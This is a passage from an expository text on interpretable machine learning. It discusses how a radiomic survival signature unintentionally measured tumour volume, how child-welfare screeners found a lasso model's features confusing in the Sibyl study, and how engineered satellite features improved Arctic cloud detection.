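Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, tested the interpretation in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019). They kept the doctors' outlines and randomly rearranged the voxels of the scans, which turns any texture into noise but leaves the tumour's volume and shape unchanged. If the signature depends on texture, it should do much worse on the shuffled scans.

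They refitted the four-feature model on the original 422 lung patients and tested it on 527 patients with head and neck cancer. It scored 0.64 with the real scans and 0.64 with the shuffled ones. (On the lung data, the shuffled version scored 0.60.)

This rules out texture as the source of the signature's accuracy in the head and neck data, but shuffling can't show whether the source is volume or shape, because the outline fixes both. Welch and colleagues therefore tested tumour volume by itself, and it also scored 0.64. Putz and Fietkau give further details of the analysis. The difference between volume and the signature was far from significant (p = 0.90). Three of the four features had rank correlations with volume between 0.76 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that they put the patients in exactly the same order as volume does. The two nonuniformity features had the highest correlations, at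 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers adjusted the features for volume, the correlations fell, and so did the features' ability to predict survival.

Compactness was the exception. Its correlation with volume was only −0.38, and it helped predict survival even when the model included volume. It is also the feature whose name best matches its formula.

### Why the selection favoured size

The signature ended up with three measures of size unintentionally. Welch and colleagues suspect that the selection procedure caused this, and its steps make that easy to believe.

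Features that track volume easily pass both stability tests. A tumour doesn't grow noticeably in 15 minutes, whereas scanner noise and the patient's breathing can easily disturb a delicate measure of texture. Different oncologists draw slightly different outlines, but this matters little for size because tumours vary so much. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) studied 183 kidney tumours between 1.5 and 15.5 centimetres across. If they all had the same shape, the largest would have about 1,100 times the volume of the smallest, so an outline that is 20% too large would hardly change a tumour's rank.

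Features that track tumour volume also tend to predict survival, since larger tumours tend to be deadlier. Aerts and colleagues had noticed that stable features generally predicted survival better, and suggested that this was because they contain less noise. Volume provides another explanation, because a feature that tracks it will be both stable and predictive.

The last step was meant to remove redundancy by taking only one feature from each group. But the groups are defined by the kind of formula, and different kinds of formula can measure the same thing. The features chosen from the intensity, texture and wavelet groups all vary with tumour volume, and no step in the procedure compared the chosen features with one another or with volume.

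### Why the weights did not reveal it

The signature's form was simple and fully transparent, but that did not make it decomposable. Each weight shows how the predicted death rate changes with a number called "nonuniformity" or "energy", but readers have to work out for themselves what that number means. Tumour volume was not one of the four features, so it had no weight for anyone to question.

A misleading feature name is hardest to detect when the effect it suggests is plausible. People noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project because it contradicted what doctors knew. In the 2014 tumour data, however, patients with high values on the heterogeneity features died sooner and patients with compact tumours lived longer, as an oncologist would expect.

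The individual weights would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the two nonuniformity features are so similar that Putz and Fietkau call them redundant. A doctor who compared their weights to find out, for instance, whether coarse or fine texture matters more would learn very little, as with the overlapping heart-rate summaries in intensive care.

The feature definitions were more informative than the weights. The supplement to the 2014 paper gave them, and the formula for energy sums over voxels without dividing by their number. Another team had already reported in 2017 that nonuniformity closely followed volume. Readers could have discovered the problem, but only by examining how the features were computed or by comparing them with volume.

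### How much of the original finding survives

Aerts and colleagues compared the signature with tumour volume in 2014 and reported that the signature did significantly better. Adding the signature to volume raised the concordance index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the three test groups. Putz and Fietkau cite these gains in defence of the original paper, though they call them moderate. They also point out that the re-analysis used a different head and neck dataset for validation, and PyRadiomics instead of the original team's code, so the feature values will have differed somewhat.

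These are fair objections to the claim that the signature measures only volume, but they give much less support to the claim that it measures heterogeneity. The formulas for energy and nonuniformity depend on size, so different software would not remove that dependence. The small gains over volume could easily come from compactness, which also added information in the re-analysis. The signature alone had already scored 0.65, 0.69 and 0.69, so adding volume to it brought no improvement, as one would expect if it already contained the information about size.

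The statistical significance of the gains is also doubtful. To compare two models, Aerts and colleagues drew 100 random samples of patients, scored both models on each, and tested the difference between the two sets of scores. With enough samples, a test like this can make a tiny difference look significant, even though the number of patients stays the same.

Putz and Fietkau conclude, more cautiously than Welch and colleagues, that at least a large part of the signature's accuracy comes from unintentionally measuring tumour volume. They also praise the original team for publishing most of its data and documenting its methods, which made the re-analysis possible.

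### Checks for hidden size

Welch and colleagues recommended that researchers test whether a new model adds anything to accepted clinical factors, check features for hidden dependencies and for overlap with one another, and use open-source software.

Some later studies have applied such checks before building a model. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) used magnetic resonance scans of a phantom, an artificial stand-in for a patient's pelvis. The researchers shuffled the intensities and looked for features not meant to measure shape that barely changed and had a correlation above 0.8 with a shape feature. They recommend excluding these features in advance because they carry no information about texture.

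Other studies add volume to the model and check whether the remaining features still contribute. *Correlating Radiomic Features of Heterogeneity on CT with Circulating Tumor DNA* compared 38 features of advanced melanoma patients' scans with the amount of tumour DNA in their blood. Many of the features depended strongly on tumour volume, and a nonuniformity feature rose almost linearly with it. Once volume was in the model, none of the 38 contributed significantly. By contrast, *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) trained a separate model on only the volume of the outlined region, and concluded that the features in its main model contained considerable information beyond volume.

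Lu and colleagues started with 1,160 features of kidney tumours. They condensed overlapping features, then excluded those tied to the thickness of the scan slices, and finally those whose correlation with the tumour's diameter was above 0.7 or below −0.7. The remaining features still divided the patients into two groups. Patients in one group died of the cancer at about three times the rate of those in the other (95% interval 1.5 to 5.7) and had recurrences at 6.6 times the rate (3.1 to 14.1).

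So image features can probably provide information beyond size. But a feature with a correlation of 0.69 stays in, although it shares nearly half its variance with diameter, and several such features might be used together to predict size quite well. The study also didn't test the final signature on patients from another source. And because Lu and colleagues used principal components to condense the features, the signature that passed their checks is harder to interpret than the one from 2014, and it is still fairly unclear what it measures.

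Predictions from engineered features can track tumour size more closely than a neural network's predictions do. In *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021), several teams predicted survival from the same patients' scans and medical records. The predictions of two models built on engineered image features had rank correlations with tumour volume of 0.79 and 0.85. The best neural network that used only the images had a correlation of 0.22, and it predicted survival better than volume did. The network apparently used something in the scans other than size, but we can't tell from the correlation what it was.

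Shuffling is now easy to run with readii, a free program for extracting radiomic features. It can shuffle the voxels inside the tumour, outside it or in the whole scan, and can also replace them with random values. If a model does just as well after shuffling only the inside of the tumour, it doesn't need the internal texture. If shuffling only the surroundings makes it worse, it was using tissue outside the tumour.

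It is less clear how many studies meet such standards. Researchers can grade a study with the Radiomics Quality Score, which runs from −8 to 36. Putz and Fietkau cite a review of lung cancer radiomics papers in which the median score was 6 and 13% of the papers had not validated their model at all. *Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) adds explainability, fairness and stricter quality control to the scheme.

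### What recent work has clarified

Researchers now better understand why feature values vary from scan to scan. An international initiative has standardised 169 features with the help of 25 research groups, so that different programs should give the same number for the same image. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a nonuniformity value can still mostly reflect tumour size even when two programs compute the same value.

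Texture features have a related problem with distance, because they count voxels instead of millimetres. If a scan has pixels one millimetre wide and slices three millimetres thick, a run of three voxels is three millimetres long within a slice but nine millimetres long across slices, and the standard formulas treat the two as equal. The usual remedy is to interpolate the scan onto a grid of equal cubes, which changes the grey values. *A Voxel-Spacing-Aware Extension of PyRadiomics for Anisotropic Texture Analysis* (Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each voxel into equal cubes with the same grey value before counting runs, so each voxel in this example becomes three cubes. The results match standard PyRadiomics exactly for all 75 texture features when the voxels are already cubes. The method gives run lengths a clearer physical meaning, but it leaves the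 factor N in the nonuniformity formula, so a larger tumour still scores higher.

The same group tested the method on 685 lung nodules and 209 breast tumours in *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation* (2026). The method's values stayed very close to those from the untouched scans, closer than the values after interpolation. Harmless nodules tend to be smaller than cancerous ones, so the researchers left shape features out of one of their main analyses to limit the influence of size. But leaving them out isn't enough by itself. In the 2014 signature, three of the four features were hidden measures of size, and none of those three was a shape feature.

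Surveys still tend to judge how readable a feature is by its group. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, rate the interpretability of intensity and shape features as high, texture features as moderate and wavelet features as low. This is reasonable for an average intensity or a volume. But energy would also get the top rating, even though readers can mistake it for a property of the tissue. Normalised nonuniformity would get only a moderate rating, although it at least removes the direct effect of size. A fairer rating would have to be based on each feature's formula.

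Researchers have also begun to use radiomic features to explain neural networks. *What Fine-Tuning Changes*, a 2026 study of a large network trained on prostate scans, relates the network's internal values to radiomic features through a linear layer, then compares the weights before and after further training on a specific task. The changes in the weights are supposed to show which image characteristics the network relies on more after this training. This approach needs features with reliable meanings. If the network came to rely more on lesion size, and the features included the unnormalised nonuniformity, readers could wrongly conclude from the weights that it had learned to recognise texture.

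## Child welfare screening: a linear model with more than 400 hand-made features

Few doctors could have worked out what the tumour signature measured without looking up its formulas. A linear model for child welfare agencies has features that people chose by hand and described in plain English, but the social workers who tried it still found many of them confusing.

### The decision and the score

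In the United States, teachers, doctors and police officers must report suspected child abuse or neglect, and anyone else may. A local child protection agency then decides whether to investigate the family. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu et al., 2021) cites national figures for 2018, when agencies received 4.3 million reports, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those they investigated. Missing a case can lead to a child's death, while a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress and damage the parents' careers.

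The researchers spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. A team there discusses each report for five to ten minutes, focusing mostly on the details of the case. The team weighs "risk factors", such as a very young child, against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

To help with this decision, the county was introducing a model that estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. Screeners see the result as a score from 1 to 20. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a similar tool by the same developers in a Colorado county. There, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The tool displayed these percentages, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score. Someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily imagine a much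 higher risk than 14%.

The score in Larimer County comes from a lasso regression with 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, past reports and their outcomes, and court cases. Lasso is a way of fitting a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The model is therefore a weighted sum, the structure that people usually call interpretable. (Easy reading was apparently not the reason for choosing it. Grimon and Mills report that the developers of their county's tool considered two methods that combine many decision trees, and picked lasso for its running time.)

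### What the screeners saw

Zytek and colleagues first watched three teams of screeners review old cases with only the model's score to help them. The score confused the screeners, and one team didn't understand it well enough to use it accurately and wanted to know how the model had reached it. Screeners often ignored the score when it differed from their own judgment.

The researchers then built Sibyl, a program that displays information about the model alongside each score. Its main screen lists the features and their contributions, calculated with a popular method called SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for this child and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. For a linear model, the usual version gives feature i a contribution of

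wᵢ·(xᵢ − average value of xᵢ)

Suppose each past report adds 0.1 to the score before it is converted to the 1–20 scale, and the average child reported to the agency has four past reports. A child with two past reports then gets a contribution of 0.1·(2 − 4) = −0.2. The two reports appear to lower the risk, although each of them raises it, because the child is being compared with other reported children. An example screen in Sibyl shows two past reports lowering a child's risk in this way.

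Another screen let users change feature values and see the new score. A third showed the typical feature values at each score, and a fourth showed the overall importance of each feature. The researchers dropped a fifth, which displayed similar past cases, because screeners feared it would encourage them to judge families by their resemblance to others.

Twelve data or social scientists with no screening experience tried the program first, followed by 13 screeners. Participants read up to seven real reports with the names changed, looked at the scores and Sibyl's screens, and decided whether to investigate. After each case they answered questions about their decision, their trust in the model and the screens that had helped. To protect privacy, the feature values were synthetic, generated to imitate real records. The table gives the share of case analyses in which participants called each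 screen helpful. Screeners completed 73 analyses and the scientists completed 75.

| Screen | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of features | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Typical feature values at each score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Overall importance of features | 0% | 0% |

Screeners reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the non-experts. One non-expert admitted that they had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred completely to the model.

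### Plain words that confused people

The screeners liked the list of contributions, but many of its entries puzzled them. One was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Every word is familiar, but a screener has to work out the double "is", undo the negation and guess what "role" means. (It presumably distinguishes the child the report is mainly about from that child's siblings.) Other entries, such as those about food aid for the family, had no obvious connection with the risk of removal.

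The child's age appeared several times, once as a number and again in a series of true-or-false features such as "child is less than 1 year old". The number could contribute little while one of the age groups contributed a lot, which looked like a contradiction. The full list contained more than 400 features, many with weights at or near zero, and one participant asked to see only the factors that mattered.

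The best-known example is a feature that lowered the predicted risk when the records gave no date of birth for either parent. A screener objected that missing birth dates could hardly be protective. Zytek and colleagues don't explain the weight, but a plausible reason is that agencies may lack birth dates for parents they have never dealt with. Grimon and Mills report that most of their tool's predictive power comes from families' earlier contact with the agency. If so, the feature partly measures how much the agency knows about a family, much as the missing-value flags in intensive care partly measured what the staff did.

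Sibyl's wording probably added to the confusion. The researchers replaced "negative contribution" with the screeners' own term, "protective factor". Social workers typically use that term for something like a reliable grandmother, but Sibyl applied it to anything that pulled the score below average, including a gap in a database.

Zytek was also first author of *The Need for Interpretable Features*, which draws on the same project. It attributes most of the screeners' confusion and distrust to the features, and little to the model or the type of explanation. The evidence is comments and observations. All the screeners used the same model, so the study can't show whether another structure would have caused more confusion or distrust. They were also naturally more likely to comment on features because their screen listed them.

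The answers about trust are more mixed. In 41 answers, participants explained why they trusted the score, and the most common reason, given in 10 of them, was that it matched their own judgement. Only 12 answers explained a lack of trust. In three of these, the participant said that the model had left out a key fact, and in another three the participant disagreed with the score. In the rest, participants objected to the weight given to some factor, wanted more information or found the information confusing. One participant noticed discrepancies between the report and Sibyl's data, which the study may have caused by combining real reports with synthetic feature values.

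Still, the comments show that a short formula and plain English were not enough. The researchers rewrote "child has siblings: FALSE" as "child does not have siblings", merged the duplicate age features, and limited the list to ten features unless the user asked for more. They did not measure whether Sibyl improves decisions, leaving that to later work.

### Ten properties of a feature

The 2022 paper also reviews how researchers define "interpretable feature". The team searched 19 leading journals and conferences for papers published since 2015 that mentioned machine learning and used this phrase or an equivalent. Of the 106 papers they found, only 30 gave any definition or measure. Seven of these defined interpretable features as features that people had selected or engineered, or features similar to those. The child welfare features easily meet this definition. Four other papers defined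 interpretable features by contrast with a neural network's internal features or with principal components, and four connected interpretability with abstract concepts.

The team instead proposed a list of more specific properties and illustrated them with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed. In that model, the feature "quality" is a score calculated from several other features, and "x12" is an engineered feature that helps the model predict but has no meaningful name.

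| Property | Meaning | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that the reader knows | Colour is blue | x12 |
| Human-worded | Described as the reader would naturally put it | Colour | Colour is blue: TRUE |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
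| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into an idea from the reader's field | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | Linked to the raw data behind it | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | x12 | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | Horsepower | Colour, as a word |
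| Model-ready | In the exact form that the model was designed to use | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

The feature "yearly miles travelled" is not simulatable because it could be a total, an average or a trend. "Simulatable" here describes a single feature, whereas Lipton uses simulatability to describe a whole model.

The last two properties often conflict with the others. Normalised horsepower suits the model because it is on the same scale as the other inputs, but a driver thinks in ordinary horsepower. Developers who want to improve the model may prefer the normalised value, while people who use its predictions will usually prefer the ordinary one. The paper distinguishes five audiences: developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers, and the people whom the decisions affect. Screeners are decision makers, and the team concluded that they mainly need features that are meaningful,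 understandable and human-worded. Screeners were also more familiar with the word "factor" than with "feature".

A feature can be predictive in the data without being meaningful to readers, because whether it is meaningful depends on what they believe. The features recording missing birth dates were understandable, and presumably predictive, but not meaningful to the screener who objected to them.

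A feature can also seem meaningful for the wrong reason, as "grey-level nonuniformity" did in the tumour signature. Simulatability is a better safeguard, because a reader who recalculates a feature can see what makes it rise. A reader can't recalculate the car's "quality" or trace it to raw data, though it has all the other properties in the table.

### Experts who wanted the raw data

The screeners asked for fewer features, described in simpler words. In two other projects in the 2022 paper, experts wanted to go back to the data that a program had used to calculate the features.

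In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) predicted complications after heart surgery, working with six clinicians at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. They used the records of 1,826 surgical patients, a quarter of whom had developed complications. As in the intensive-care study, a program summarised each series of measurements with features such as its mean, standard deviation and trend. The clinicians could not easily judge what a high "trend" in blood pressure meant for a patient. All six wanted to see the original records behind the features that interested them, but one said that looking these up by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

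Cheng and colleagues built a program that links each feature to the measurements behind it and highlights the stretches that most affect the feature's value. It finds them by replacing a short stretch with a straight line, recalculating the feature and measuring the change. The two most senior clinicians preferred to read the records and make their own prediction before looking at the model's. Clinicians who had no clear view of the case started from the list of features and worked back to the records.

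The highlights mark the measurements that most affect a feature, which may not be the ones that most affect the prediction. Cheng and colleagues chose this method because surgical patients have thousands of measurements, so removing a few would hardly change the prediction.

The other project was about detecting infected computers. Some malicious programs find the attacker's server by generating a long list of internet addresses from a rule the attacker also has. The attacker registers one of the addresses, and the infected machine tries them until one responds. The model's features were signs of this, such as a large number of failed lookups or random-looking addresses. Before responding to an alarm, security analysts needed to see which addresses the machine had tried, and these were in the logs but not in the features.

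The professions probably differ in this way because of their usual work. Clinicians and security analysts read measurements and logs every day, so a statistical summary can get in the way. The screeners' model summarises agency records that screeners would otherwise have to search under time pressure. But the difference is one of degree. Screeners based their decisions mostly on the written report, and one participant in the Sibyl study wanted to see the family's other reports. In online education, another of the paper's projects, instructors found broad concepts such as "participation" the most useful but also wanted to know where these came from.

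### Translating features back

The team proposes translating features into terms the reader understands before displaying an explanation. Data scientists routinely transform features to suit a model. For example, one-hot encoding turns a category such as gender into true-or-false features, one for each possible value. Standardisation expresses a number as its distance from the average, and binning divides numbers into ranges. *The Need for Interpretable Features* recommends reversing such steps or replacing them with ones that make sense to the reader. Some of its examples come from the screening model and others from data on forests in Colorado.

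| Translation | In the model | For the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Undo one-hot encoding | Gender is female: TRUE | Gender: female |
| Undo scaling | Elevation 0.784 | Elevation 3,179 m |
| Replace arbitrary bins | Elevation 2,525–3,192 m | Subalpine zone |
| Combine related counts | Physical, sexual and emotional abuse reports | Total reports |

The translated explanation may no longer describe the model's calculation. The paper acknowledges this risk and gives an example of deliberate abuse. If a model that predicts reoffending gives Black people higher scores, its developer could hide the effect by including race in a broad category called "socioeconomic factors".

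A linear model makes the risk easy to test. Undoing the scaling is harmless, because the contribution belongs to the same quantity in different units. Undoing one-hot encoding can even improve the explanation. Suppose half the children are boys, and boys score 0.4 higher than girls when all else is equal. The model has one feature for boys and one for girls, so training can express this difference in many ways. These are three of them, with the SHAP contributions for a boy:

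| Weight on "boy" | Weight on "girl" | Contribution of "boy: TRUE" | Contribution of "girl: FALSE" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With a suitable constant, all three versions make the same predictions. They also have the same lasso penalty, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 0.4 in each. The individual features' contributions are therefore arbitrary, but their total is the same in every version. The final version of Sibyl adds up such contributions and shows one total per category.

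Merging the duplicate age features works for the same reason. A child's age determines the age group, so their combined contribution depends only on age, and plotting it would give a curve like those in the pneumonia model. Merging them also fixes a fault in the sandbox, where a user could change a child's age from 2 to 10 while leaving "between the ages of 1 and 3" set to true.

Combining counts is less safe because a correct total can hide that the model weights different kinds of report differently. Suppose each physical abuse report adds 0.4 to the score and each emotional abuse report adds 0.1. One child has one physical and two emotional reports, which add 0.6, and another has three physical reports, which add 1.2. If the screen shows only "total reports: 3" for both children, a screener will see the same value with different effects and no reason for the difference.

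A correct total can also hide opposite effects. If race adds 0.5 to somebody's score and income takes off 0.5, "socioeconomic factors" contribute zero. Letting the reader open each group, as Cheng and colleagues do, is a partial protection. (In models where features interact, even the total only approximates the effect of removing the whole group, as they point out.)

Binning a feature before calculating the explanation is riskier still. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained one person's result from a model that predicts income. When they used the person's exact age, it was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges without changing the model, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. They also found that merging White people with Black or Asian people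 could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. A lender could use such choices to hide discrimination.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) worked out what such an explanation describes. Patel trained a random forest on American census data, froze it, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. SHAP then correctly explains the original model's prediction for a slightly different person, one whose age really is the midpoint, against a comparison group with ages rounded in the same way.

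Depending on how Patel divided the ages, between 45% and 94% of 120 people had a large change in age's contribution without any change in their predicted class. "Large" here meant larger than 95% of the random variation between repeated SHAP runs, so these changes could still be small in absolute terms. The ranking of features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found much bigger shifts in ranking with different data and another kind of model, so the size of the problem varies.

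These results support calculating contributions from the model's own features and then translating them. Sibyl does this with its merged age and category features. A reader who needs to audit the model, not just use it for one case, should also be able to see the original features.

### Screening tools in 2025 and 2026

Child welfare agencies across North America increasingly use such tools, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one since August 2016. In its official description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county calls the tool the first of its kind in child welfare and stresses that it supports professional judgement without replacing it. Oregon has dropped its tool, and Grimon and Mills note that some other states have held back because of concerns about bias.

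The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Screening teams could see the score only for randomly chosen families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation did not change. After the trial, the county made the tool available for all families.

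The teams got these results without explanations of individual scores. The full list of candidate features is public, but the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which ones the lasso selected. The trial therefore suggests that a score can help people who can't see its weights. It didn't test whether explanations like Sibyl's would have helped them more.

The workers knew what kinds of information the model used and left out. Its features cover demographics and the family's history with the agency, but not the allegation in the current report. A child with no history could get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to things outside the model, such as family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances, rather than simply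 following the score.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the scores had a more limited influence. Caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores, and they rarely changed their decisions to match a score they disagreed with. They blamed such disagreements on the algorithm's reliance on past records and its lack of information about the family's situation, and both criticisms would be accurate for a tool like the one in the trial.

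Critics also object to what the tools measure. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes research that criticises them for scoring families' deficits instead of their strengths. Some tools even use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. Youth Today carried an Associated Press investigation into several agencies' algorithms, which found that they had used race, poverty, disability and family size, either directly or through proxies. A proxy is a feature that correlates with the attribute it stands in for, so a harmless name can conceal it. (The tool in the randomised trial excludes race, ethnicity and disability, but leaving out those columns doesn't rule out proxies for them.)

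In Allegheny County, several people filed civil rights complaints about the screening tool in 2022. WESA (2023) reported that Justice Department lawyers had urged people to submit them, over concerns about bias against people with disabilities. One couple with disabilities, whose baby the agency took into care after a hospital visit, believe that the tool may have flagged them for that reason. They found out that the agency used it only after the case had begun, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

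Families also need to know what the score means. Allegheny County's page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care, as a proxy for long-term maltreatment. Placement depends partly on agency and court decisions, so a high score could reflect how the authorities have treated similar families as well as the danger to the child.

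## Engineered features that make a model clearer: Arctic clouds and features written by language models

Many of the engineered features in the child welfare model made it harder to understand. But in a study of Arctic clouds, scientists could follow a model that used three engineered features more easily than one that used the raw data.

Climate researchers need to know how much cloud covers the Arctic because their models predict that rising carbon dioxide will affect surface temperatures most strongly there. Clouds are hard to pick out in satellite images of the region because snow and ice are about as bright and cold as clouds. *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2008) uses images from MISR, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite. MISR's nine cameras photograph the same ground from different angles, with one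 pointing straight down and the others angled forwards or backwards along the satellite's path.

### Looking for ice instead of cloud

One existing method looked for clouds by matching them across images from three angles. This works well over dark ocean or forest but badly over snow. Shi and colleagues looked for clear ground instead. NASA aligns the nine images so that each spot on the ground falls on the same pixel in all of them. A ridge of ice therefore appears in the same place from every angle, while a cloud above the ground seems to shift from one image to the next.

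Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues (2007), in *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, give the formulas for the three features. All of them use the brightness of red light. The first is the correlation between two views of the same block of 8 by 8 pixels, about 2.2 kilometres across:

LC = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(nᵢ − n̄) / (63·σ_f·σ_n)

The n's are the 64 brightness values seen from straight above, and the f's are the values from a forward camera. The bars mark averages, and the σ's are standard deviations. LC is close to 1 if both images show the same pattern, as they do over clear, rugged ice. (The final feature averages the LC of two forward cameras.)

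Correlation fails over smooth ice, such as a frozen river, which has no pattern to match. The second feature, σ_n, deals with this by measuring how much the brightness varies in the view from above.

Correlation also fails with very thin clouds, and with clouds so low that they hardly shift between images. The third feature detects these from the way they scatter sunlight:

NDAI = (F − N)/(F + N)

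F is the brightness from the most steeply tilted forward camera, and N is the brightness from above. Snow and ice scatter light fairly evenly, whereas clouds scatter much of it forward. If a patch of ice has a brightness of 100 from above and 110 from the forward camera, its NDAI is 10/210, or about 0.05. A cloud with values of 100 and 180 has an NDAI of 80/280, or about 0.29.

A pixel counts as clear if σ_n is below 2, or if LC is above 0.75 and NDAI is below a threshold that the program sets for each scene. To find this threshold, the program looks for the dip between the two humps in the scene's NDAI values, one for clear pixels and one for cloudy ones. Here is the rule at work on some invented values, with an NDAI threshold of 0.2:

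| What is there | σ_n | LC | NDAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged ice | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Clear |
| Frozen river | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Clear |
| High cloud | 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Cloudy |
| Thin cloud over rugged ice | 8 | 0.90 | 0.29 | Cloudy |
| Very smooth cloud | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | Clear (wrong) |

The first feature resembles how a human expert labels the images. Eugene Clothiaux, a meteorologist on the team, labelled them by hand, and he began by playing the nine views as a short film and watching for anything that moved (Yu, 2007, *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images*, a talk about the project).

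### Accuracy with and without the features

The rule classified all of the roughly five million pixels and agreed with the expert labels on 92% of them. Of the two MISR methods then in use, one was 80% accurate but classified only 27% of pixels, and the other was 83% accurate and classified 70%.

The labelled pixels were easier than average to classify because the team left out the edges of clear and cloudy areas, so they describe their accuracy figures as upper bounds. They also compared the rule with NASA's cloud map from MODIS, another instrument on the same satellite, which measures many wavelengths, including heat. In partly cloudy scenes, the two methods agreed on 88% of the labelled pixels but only 71% of the unlabelled ones. The MODIS map was also 92% accurate on the labelled pixels, so the three features let MISR match MODIS's accuracy on them.

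The 2007 study also shows how much the features contributed to accuracy. It used quadratic discriminant analysis, a simple classifier that describes each group of pixels by its average feature values and by how those values vary together. The classifier then assigns each new pixel to the group that fits it better. Describing a group takes nine numbers with the three features and 20 with MISR's five raw brightness values. The table gives the accuracy for 32 partly cloudy scenes. The automatic labels come from pixels on which the three-feature rule and the MODIS map agreed.

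| Instrument | Expert labels, raw data | Expert labels, features | Automatic labels, raw data | Automatic labels, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISR | 87.51% | 88.45% | 85.23% | 88.05% |
| MODIS | 96.43% | 95.98% | 93.62% | 93.61% |
| Both | 96.98% | 96.99% | 93.74% | 93.39% |

The three MISR features improved accuracy by less than one percentage point when the models were trained on expert labels, and by nearly three points when they were trained on automatic labels. The features had an advantage in the second case because the rule that helped produce the automatic labels also uses them. The MODIS features made little difference or were slightly worse than the raw data.

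The plain threshold rule did just as well, scoring 88.63% on the same scenes, and it barely used expert labels. On one image, Yu compared it with two classifiers trained on its output. The rule scored 94.0%, quadratic discriminant analysis 95.9%, and a support vector machine, whose formula is much harder to read, 96.2%. So the features made a short, readable rule possible with little loss of accuracy.

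The engineered features probably also help a classifier work on images from days it wasn't trained on, which the table doesn't show. Yu reports that the raw brightness of clear and cloudy pixels changes from one orbit to the next, so a classifier trained on one day's brightness values does badly on another day's. The features are more stable, although the NDAI threshold still has to change from scene to scene. The 2007 study appears to have refitted its classifier for each partly cloudy scene, which would hide most of this advantage.

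Because the features have a physical meaning, the team could also explain the rule's mistakes. The rule was only about 70% accurate in a few areas. Yu traced some errors to very smooth clouds and others to images that NASA's software had aligned poorly, which lowers the correlation over clear ground. One can also predict from the physics that the rule would fail over Antarctica unless NDAI switched to the satellite's backward cameras, which receive the forward-scattered light there. Users of an unexplained learned feature would have had to discover this from its errors.

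### When engineering helps

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses the cloud study to explain when engineered features make a model easier to interpret. Informative features can simplify the relationship the model has to learn, so a simple model is enough. Engineered features can also mean more to a particular audience than the raw data.

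Their other example is the body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. An extra kilogram adds 0.39 to the index of someone 1.60 metres tall and 0.25 to that of someone 2.00 metres tall. A linear model with weight and height as separate features can't express this difference, because it gives each kilogram the same effect at every height. With the index as a feature, the model needs only one coefficient, and doctors already know what the index means.

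A feature can simplify the relationship and still mislead its audience, as three of the four features in the tumour signature did, so it helps to check what else changes a feature's value. In the cloud rule, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles σ_n but leaves LC and NDAI unchanged. Because the threshold for σ_n is fixed at 2, the rule might misclassify more clouds as smooth ice in dim light.

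### The cost of expertise

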